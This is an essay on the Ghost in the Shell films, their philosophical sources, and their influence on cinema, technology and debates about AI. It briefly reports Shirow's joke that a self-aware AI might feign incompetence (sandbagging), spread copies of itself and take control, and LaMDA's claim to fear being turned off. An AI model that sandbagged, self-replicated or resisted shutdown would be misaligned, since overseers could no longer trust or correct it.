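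Batou supports the fictional Haraway with a story about Descartes. He says that Descartes didn't distinguish people from machines, and that after his five-year-old daughter Francine died, Descartes named a doll after her and doted on it. Francine was real and died in 1640, but the doll is a later legend. Batou is also wrong about the philosophy, because Descartes thought that animals were machines but that humans had minds no machine could have.

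Descartes proposed a way to tell a machine from a person. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that cries out in pain when someone touches it in the right place. He thought the cry would prove nothing, because the machine still couldn't give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. The gynoids' "Help me" is that kind of cry. Nobody in the film tries to have a conversation with a gynoid, so nobody finds out whether one could pass his test.

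### Kim, Hadaly and Bellmer

Kim prefers dolls to people. He has moved his cyberbrain into a doll's body and seems to believe that this has made him immortal, according to Analyzing Oshii's *Blade Runner, Subliminals, and Numbers in Innocence*. He says that humans can't match a doll's grace because they are aware of themselves, and that perfection is possible only for dolls, which have no consciousness, and gods, whose consciousness is infinite. Kim takes this from Heinrich von Kleist's *On the Marionette Theatre* (1810), where a dancer admires puppets because they are incapable of affectation.

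Self-consciousness spoils some movements, such as walking past a crowd. But this doesn't show that it would be better to be a doll, because nothing can go well or badly for something without consciousness. Kim doesn't follow his own argument, since he kept his brain. By his standard, Locus Solus ruins its dolls by giving them ghosts.

Oshii had some sympathy with him. In *Wired for cynicism*, a September 2004 interview in the Los Angeles Times, he said that rather than hang on to being human, "maybe it would be better for people to become dolls." He offered this as the film's one bit of hope, although the girl in the capsule, who has come closer than most people to becoming a doll, opposes the idea.

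The gynoids' model name, Hadaly, comes from *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), a novel by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam. In it, a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android of that name for a friend who loves a woman's beauty but can't bear her personality. *Innocence* opens with the novel's line that if our gods and hopes are only scientific phenomena, then so is our love. The novel also has something like ghost dubbing, in which a woman in a hypnotic trance lends Hadaly a mind. She is dead by the end. In both stories, someone else's mind is sacrificed to give a man a more agreeable companion.

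The gynoids' bodies are based on the work of Hans Bellmer, a German artist who built life-size dolls of girls in the 1930s. His 1935 doll had ball joints that let him double and rearrange its parts. Oshii told The Village Voice, in *Oshii and the Pink Robots*, that he and his crew saw a Bellmer show in New York and visited toy factories in Germany and Italy. The scene in which the first gynoid tears open its chest copies Bellmer's *Rose ouverte la nuit* (1934). Tong contrasts the gynoids, whose joints and tubes make them look easy to take apart and replace, with Kusanagi, whose artificial body imitates human muscle and bone.

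Steven T. Brown's essay *Machinic Desires* (2008) connects these dolls with the uncanny, the unease people feel when something familiar turns strange, such as a doll that might be alive. Anderson-Lehman's *Animating Biopolitics* (2014) summarises Brown's view that Oshii blurs the border between humans and machines, so that viewers notice what is mechanical in humans as well as what is human in machines. The detectives and Kim talk largely in quotations, from the Buddha to Richard Dawkins, so Brown calls the characters "talking dolls". If he is right, having a voice distinguishes humans from dolls less than Kusanagi thinks, because the humans are using other people's words too.

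### Humans, animals and robots

Oshii is often quoted, usually without a source, as saying that the film "concludes that all forms of life – humans, animals and robots – are equal". In interviews he is less even-handed. He told the Los Angeles Times that people are rotten, and that he feels lonelier with them than alone but is happy with his dog. In The A.V. Club's *Mamoru Oshii*, also from 2004, he said that to portray humans you should film something else, and that he used animals. Twenty years later he told the official website The Ghost in the Shell that cyborgs were the most fascinating way to express what humanity is. In these last two remarks, he treats animals and cyborgs mainly as ways to show something about humans.

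Oshii told Animage that he had asked his animators not to put soul into the doll-like figures, and to give Batou and Togusa a more human presence. Anderson-Lehman reports that, in a documentary about the production, one of the supervising animators said that only Batou's basset hound could move freely.

The story doesn't support the claim about robots very well either. Batou pities the gynoids because they have souls, which came from human girls. The synopsis in the Cannes Film Festival's *Innocence* describes dolls as robots "with no human elements at all", and the film never says what anyone would owe to such a robot. Nor does anyone ask whether the gynoid whose body Kusanagi borrows for the fight and then leaves behind had a ghost of its own.

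The dog supports Oshii better. It is a clone, as Tong notes, and Batou loves it anyway. Cloning copies a body rather than a mind, so the parallel with the gynoids isn't exact, but Batou plainly doesn't think a creature is worthless because it is a copy. Lozano-Méndez finds a more modest idea in Oshii's work, that however people change, they must still decide how to relate to other living beings, whatever bodies those beings have. That idea fits the ending better than equality does. Batou can think the girl owed the gynoids some consideration without thinking she owed them as much as she owed the policemen.

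### Trafficking, feeling and display

Tong reads ghost dubbing as human trafficking. She starts from the United Nations definition, which covers moving or holding people by force, fraud or abuse of power in order to exploit them. She also uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of biopolitics, in which power works by managing life as well as by threatening death. Kusanagi's employer owned her body, and Locus Solus goes further by turning girls' minds into stock that it can copy without limit. The UN definition is enough to cover the girls, but it covers the gynoids only if they are people, which it doesn't settle. Biopolitics is more useful for explaining the wider setting, in which a company gives gynoids to officials and puts its factory where no country has clear authority.

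Sharalyn Orbaugh, who read the first film as a story about reproduction, turned to emotion in her later essays. According to Tong, she traces *Innocence* to an interviewer's question about the sense in which people would still be human without memory or a body. Oshii answered *omoi*, a Japanese word that can mean thought, feeling or love. Tong objects that Orbaugh never explains who would feel it. This is the important question for the gynoids, because their distress might be their own or only a copy of a girl's behaviour.

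Some viewers may feel that *Innocence* does what it condemns. The first gynoid is nearly naked and looks like a young girl, and the long opening title sequence shows a body like hers being built. In *Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell 2*, Clément (2011) partly answers this objection by saying that Oshii was already reflecting on the sexualization of fictional characters years before Tokyo tightened its rules for manga and anime. Brown similarly defends Bellmer, saying that Bellmer's violence was aimed at the Nazi ideal of the perfect body and didn't hurt any actual person.

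These replies work fairly well for the gynoids, whose visible joints and splitting faces make them more frightening than alluring, but they don't help with the human girls. Tong observes that the girls in the capsules look identical and hardly respond to anything. Only one of them speaks, and Batou scolds her. Oshii could have given the girls more to say, since his film is so focused on those without a voice.

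*Innocence* competed for the main prize at Cannes in 2004, which few animated films have done. Reviewers agreed that it was beautiful but disagreed about its other qualities. Manohla Dargis praised it in the *New York Times*. Jae-Ha Kim gave it two stars in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, calling it "excessively philosophical" and so lacking in humanity that it was almost painful to watch, though she conceded that this might be the point. The lack of humanity was at least partly deliberate, since Oshii had told his animators not to draw the dolls as human beings.

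## Influence on films, scholars and debates about AI, 1996 to 2026

The 1995 film took only about $10 million in cinemas worldwide and found most of its audience on home video. In August 1996 it became the first Japanese film to top the video sales chart of the American magazine *Billboard*, with over 200,000 cassettes sold. By 2002 it had sold more than 1.6 million copies, over a million of them in the United States and only about 100,000 in Japan. *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime*, an article by a teacher at Aichi University in Japan, reports that the film was "a kind of sacred script" for students from the United States, France and Germany, but that many of the Japanese students did not know it.

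People have credited the manga and the films with inspiring other films, inventions and ideas about AI. In a few cases the person influenced has said so. More often a critic has noticed a likeness, which may have another explanation.

### The Matrix

The best-known claim is about *The Matrix* (1999), the Wachowskis' film about people who unknowingly live in a computer simulation. The producer Joel Silver recalled that they pitched it by showing him a Japanese cartoon and saying, "We want to do that, for real". His words don't name the cartoon. Bold Entrance's *Source Code* quotes them and says it was "most likely" *Ghost in the Shell*. *A Myth About Truth, Reality, and Self-Actualization* (2016) names the film, but introduces the anecdote with "Story goes".

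The Wachowskis themselves gave better evidence in a 1999 online chat for Warner Bros. They named *Ghost in the Shell*, *Akira* and *Ninja Scroll*, and said they had tried to bring over the way anime plays with time and space in its action scenes. Looper's *The Three Classic Anime Movies That Inspired The Matrix* lists the same three films and refers to the chat.

The influence is real, but they described a way of staging action. The green characters that run down the screen in *The Matrix* also look like the opening credits of *Ghost in the Shell*, and people enter the simulation through a socket at the back of the head, where Shirow's characters plug in their cables. The plug may have more than one source, since Bold Entrance traces the way the characters deal with the virtual world to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984).

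The Wachowskis did not borrow the Puppet Master for *The Matrix* (1999). The main program in their film is Agent Smith. BFI's *The Matrix* explains that his job is to rid the system of threats. He tells a prisoner that he hates the simulation and wants to get out, but he never asks for rights.

Two releases from 2003 have closer parallels with *Ghost in the Shell*. In *The Animatrix*, a collection of animated shorts, a robot on trial for killing its owner says that it did not want to die, and the United Nations refuses to admit a nation of machines. In *The Matrix Revolutions*, Smith has copied himself over everyone in the simulation, and the machines destroy all the copies through one of them. The Puppet Master feared this kind of death, and gave it as a reason why copying itself was not enough. The Wachowskis knew Oshii's film and may have had it in mind, but the resemblances don't prove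 that it influenced these scenes. Eando Binder had already written about a robot on trial for murder in a story published in 1939.

### Other films and the 2017 remake

Critics have claimed that *Ghost in the Shell* influenced many other works. Karl De Mesa, writing for the Philippine news site Rappler, lists Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, *Surrogates*, *Ex Machina* and the television series *Dollhouse* and *Westworld*. He quotes none of their makers, and several of these works have better-documented origins. *A.I.* grew out of a 1969 story by Brian Aldiss, which Stanley Kubrick spent years developing. Alex Garland has said that a book on consciousness by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan helped inspire *Ex Machina*. *Westworld* is based on a 1973 film.

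Machines that become self-aware were also common in fiction before Shirow. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an artificial intelligence schemes to merge with another and becomes something new, so a later writer could have taken the idea of a merger from Gibson. James Cameron called *Ghost in the Shell* the first truly adult animated film to reach "a level of literary and visual excellence", and critics have compared it with his *Avatar*, but his praise does not show that he drew on it.

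The 2017 Hollywood remake, directed by Rupert Sanders and starring Scarlett Johansson as the Major, replaced the Puppet Master with a human. It could have introduced the original program to a much larger audience. The Major instead hunts a hacker called Kuze, a name taken from one of the television series. A robotics company seized them both when they were young runaways, put their brains into artificial bodies and gave her false memories. Kuze is killing the scientists responsible. Near the end he invites her to join him in a network he has built, and she declines before a sniper kills him.

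This change removes the question of whether a program can have a mind, because Kuze has a human brain. The remake is about what a company did to two people, which makes it closer to *Innocence* than to the film it remakes. Its Major also decides, contrary to the Puppet Master, that actions define people more than memories do.

### An invisibility cloak

The best-attested influence on technology came from the manga's "optical camouflage", which makes Kusanagi nearly invisible. The Japanese engineer Masahiko Inami has said that the manga gave him the idea for a real version. In an interview with Sawaji in *Here's Looking Through You!*, he recalled that when he was a doctoral student, a research associate handed him the book and said, "If you want to have a discussion with me, read this." Inami was then working on three-dimensional images, and he realised that he might hide an object by projecting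 the scenery behind it onto its surface.

*Optical camouflage using retro-reflective projection technology* (Inami, Kawakami and Tachi, 2003) describes a system in which a camera films the background and a projector with a small iris throws the picture onto a cloak. Ordinary cloth would distort the picture and scatter the light, so the cloak is made of retroreflective material, the kind used in road signs, which sends light back the way it came. Someone looking along the projector's beam sees a bright picture of what the wearer is blocking.

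Inami first showed his optical camouflage in 1999 at SIGGRAPH, an American computer graphics conference, where it drew a long queue although it was a sideshow to his main research. He hoped it would let surgeons see past their own hands and drivers see through the inside of a car. It is much less capable than Kusanagi's version. Inverse compared a 2012 coat by Susumu Tachi with her suit and noted that the coat does not blend in seamlessly. Even so, Inami's statement is stronger evidence of influence than any for the works' ideas about machine minds.

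### Law, philosophy and AI research

Scholars were discussing rights for machines before the *Ghost in the Shell* manga appeared in English in 1995. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the civil rights of robots in 1964, and the law professor Lawrence Solum published "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" in 1992. Later work on AI and moral status rarely refers to Shirow or Oshii.

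A few scholars use the works explicitly. Corbett's *Beyond Ghost in the (Human) Shell* (2009), published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, starts from Donna Haraway's idea of the cyborg as a figure that unsettles old categories. Corbett discussed Kusanagi's gender and called her "overtly feminine, and clearly non-female". In *Law and the Machine* (2015), the legal scholar Thomas Giddens used the manga to ask where the law should draw the line between human and machine. He looked at the point where a person becomes a cyborg, and at how the idea of a ghost makes that line seem firmer than it is. He said he would not answer the question because he wanted to show how uncertain the boundary is.

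Both concentrate on the cyborg, although the Puppet Master's request for asylum is more obviously relevant to AI rights. Lozano-Méndez asked whether the Puppet Master could claim human rights, but did so in a study of Oshii's films.

Philosophers who write about AI have mostly not used either character. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys arguments over whether an AI must be conscious to have moral status. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that it must be, because leading theories of well-being and of mental states together imply that some AI systems could have well-being without consciousness. Ladak argues that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough. Ladak's argument does not draw on the film, but it could support the Puppet Master's case for moral status, since the character clearly has goals whether or not it feels anything.

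Writers who do argue from fiction often choose works other than *Ghost in the Shell*. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) takes an example of consciousness without a biological body from Jeanette Winterson's novel *The Stone Gods* (2007). The example is Spike, a robot more thoughtful than the humans around her, who have stopped their bodies from ageing. Even Edwards (2026), who wanted a Japanese work about AI and legal personhood for *Digital Monsters*, chose the children's series *Digimon Adventure* (2020). Edwards wanted a Japanese work partly because a Royal Society project had recommended looking beyond Hollywood, and picked *Digimon* because its digital creatures take many bodily forms and can be friends or enemies. Edwards concludes that the law should place AI somewhere between a person and a tool.

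Governments have also given machines a legal status, independently of Ghost in the Shell. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen, and the next month the Shibuya ward of Tokyo made a chatbot a resident. These were publicity gestures, and neither machine had to argue its case the way the Puppet Master does.

### Japanese ideas about AI

*Ghost in the Shell* is also less central to accounts of how Japan imagines AI than a foreign fan might expect. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* singles out two cartoons about friendly robots, *Astro Boy* (1952) and *Doraemon* (1969), as having shaped Japanese views of robots and inspired developers. Inami, too, told Sawaji that he still read *Doraemon* for research ideas. According to the contents listed by the bookseller Abbey's, the chapter on Japan in Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Imagining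 AI* (2023) is about engineers who want to build robots with "heart".

Kodansha, the manga's publisher, has tried to bring it into these discussions. In 2023 it started a project of interviews and essays, with a first issue edited by the critic Naoya Fujita, according to the official website The Ghost in the Shell. One interview, *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023), is with Youichiro Miyake, who researches AI at the University of Tokyo and develops it for games. Miyake contrasts "Western AI", which works from the top down through words and logic, with "Eastern AI", which starts from bodies and relationships. He had already coined these terms in his own books. The introduction also says that Western AI will inevitably reach an impasse, but this had not happened by late 2026.

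Nobody designed the Puppet Master's self-awareness from the top down, but it had no body when it became self-aware, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side.

In Kodansha's *Inheritance of Memory and Plurality of the Future* (2023), the philosopher Reina Saijo, who works on the ethics of robots, talks with an artist and a media scholar. They begin with Kusanagi's unstable identity and go on to discuss whether AI could pass on a community's memories. Saijo draws explicitly on the series, though Kodansha arranged the conversation.

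### What Shirow and Oshii say about real AI

In 2025 Shirow answered questions by email from the newspaper Nikkei Asia, in an interview that KrASIA republished as *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator*. He was calm about the merger of humans and machines, calling it an "advanced functional enhancement" and comparing it to people's constant use of smartphones. He said railways and telephones had extended human powers without making anyone less human, and he saw AI as another such step.

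The comparison fits what Kusanagi gains, and it agrees with how he explained the ending in 2023. But it leaves out the Puppet Master, which, unlike a phone, has wishes of its own. Buying a phone also doesn't normally raise the question of whether the buyer still exists.

Shirow doubted that human-like AI was close, because AI still had trouble recognising its own errors and society had not worked out how to regulate it. If it came, he thought the greatest risk would be that people relied on it for social decisions while political and religious interests shaped its values. He wondered how it would answer questions about abortion or disputed territory, and expected the answers to reflect the companies and nations behind it. Project 2501 partly fits this expectation, since Section 6 built it to serve a few chosen organisations, but as the Puppet Master it ends up with aims that its makers tried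 to suppress.

He also joked that a self-aware AI might "feign incompetence", copy its code across the internet and wait while humans improved its power supply, until it could reproduce without them and perhaps take control. AI safety researchers do test for feigned incompetence, which they call sandbagging. Shirow's AI character instead announces itself and asks for asylum.

The same article partly answers an older question about Shirow's sources. A 2025 exhibition of his work in Tokyo listed Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* among his influences, although Shirow had not mentioned it in his interviews of 1998 and 2023. This makes it more likely that Hofstadter influenced him, but it doesn't show that Shirow had read the book before he created the Puppet Master.

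Oshii discussed AI in March 2026 with Kenji Kamiyama, who directed the television series *Stand Alone Complex*. In *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time* (Fujimura 2026), Kamiyama complained that AI had turned into "a highly sophisticated search tool", and Oshii said that it mostly recombined data already online. These descriptions were already out of date, since AI systems were by then writing and testing software on their own. But Oshii expected AI to go further. He said researchers had told him they wanted to create an intelligence with its own emotions and logic, and he thought the Puppet Master might be something like that.

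Kamiyama said he would like an AI to surprise him by declaring that it was a life form or by seeking political asylum. Something similar had already happened in 2022, when Google's chatbot LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine believed it and found it a lawyer, and Google dismissed him. Such declarations are weaker evidence when they come from chatbots, because chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes stories where machines like the Puppet Master say these things.

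Oshii said that philosophy could count the Puppet Master as a life form but science could not, since science has no clear definition of life. He had deliberately left open whether it was alive. He was more definite that intelligence and emotion need a body, saying that without one "neither intelligence nor emotion can reside".

This seems to conflict with his film, in which the Puppet Master is self-aware before it has a body. It also seems to conflict with real AI, because programs without bodies can already reason through difficult problems. He may be right about emotion, which in humans has a lot to do with the body, but he gave no argument that the same must be true of machines.

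Kamiyama had a more specific reason for caring about bodies. His series has talking tanks called Tachikoma, successors to the manga's Fuchikoma, which regularly share all their memories yet develop different personalities. He thought they differed because each had its own body. But they could differ just because each has its own experiences between sharings. Two copies of a program that talked to different people would also have different experiences, even without bodies.

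### The exhibition and series of 2026

From January to April 2026 the Tokyo Node gallery held an exhibition called *Ghost and the Shell*. Its director, Isao Kuwana, told Fashion Headline that the "and" was deliberate, because he wanted visitors to ask what they perceive as ghost and what as shell now that the two are no longer easy to separate. Kawase (2026), in *Has the future envisioned by "Ghost in the Shell" come to pass?*, reports that Kuwana meant to get beyond dualism. Replacing "in" with "and" doesn't obviously do that, since the new title still names two things.

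One exhibit let visitors talk to a model Tachikoma with an AI voice. In Reactor's *30 Years of Soul-Searching at Ghost in the Shell* (2026), the novelist Leah Thomas describes asking it whether it loved cats. It said it did, but that it was "only an AI" and could not pet them. The Puppet Master, by contrast, had denied being an AI to be taken seriously. Thomas opposes today's AI because of what it does to art, jobs and resources, but she felt conflicted because the robot delighted her. She felt that fictional AI had been a test of human empathy, while real AI was a commercial tool that exploits people. However, the fictional AIs also begin as tools or products, since the Puppet Master is a government's espionage tool and Locus Solus sells its gynoids.

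The studio Science Saru adapted the original manga as a ten-part television series, *The Ghost in the Shell*, which ran from 7 July to 8 September 2026. In *'The Ghost in the Shell' Director, Character Designer on Keeping Motoko True* (Colbert, 2026), the director, Mokochan, and the character designer, Shuhei Handa, said they preferred drawing by hand to using AI. Mokochan said the manga was about "the mysterious part of the human being", and Handa said its main concept was the human body, but neither mentioned the program in the story that claims to be alive without a body.

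The series keeps the Puppet Master and makes Section 6 more plainly its persecutor. Nakamura orders its destruction because he fears it is becoming self-aware, and it flees, whereas in the 1995 film its programmers only try to isolate it. In the series, Section 9 recovers its body after a bomb has damaged it beyond repair. Kusanagi connects to the dying program and has a vision of it rising to godhood, and afterwards she and Batou argue about whether it was ever really alive. The manga has a similar scene with an angel, and KrASIA notes that Shirow allows in his annotations that Kusanagi may have imagined it.

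The Puppet Master returns in the last episode to propose the merger, and this time Kusanagi clearly agrees, as she does in the manga. In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations*, a discussion with Colbert (2026), Chris Person found the series much closer to a police procedural than Oshii's "transcendental, almost Catholic" film. The Fuchikoma also return and debate whether to rebel against humanity, but cannot reach a conclusion.
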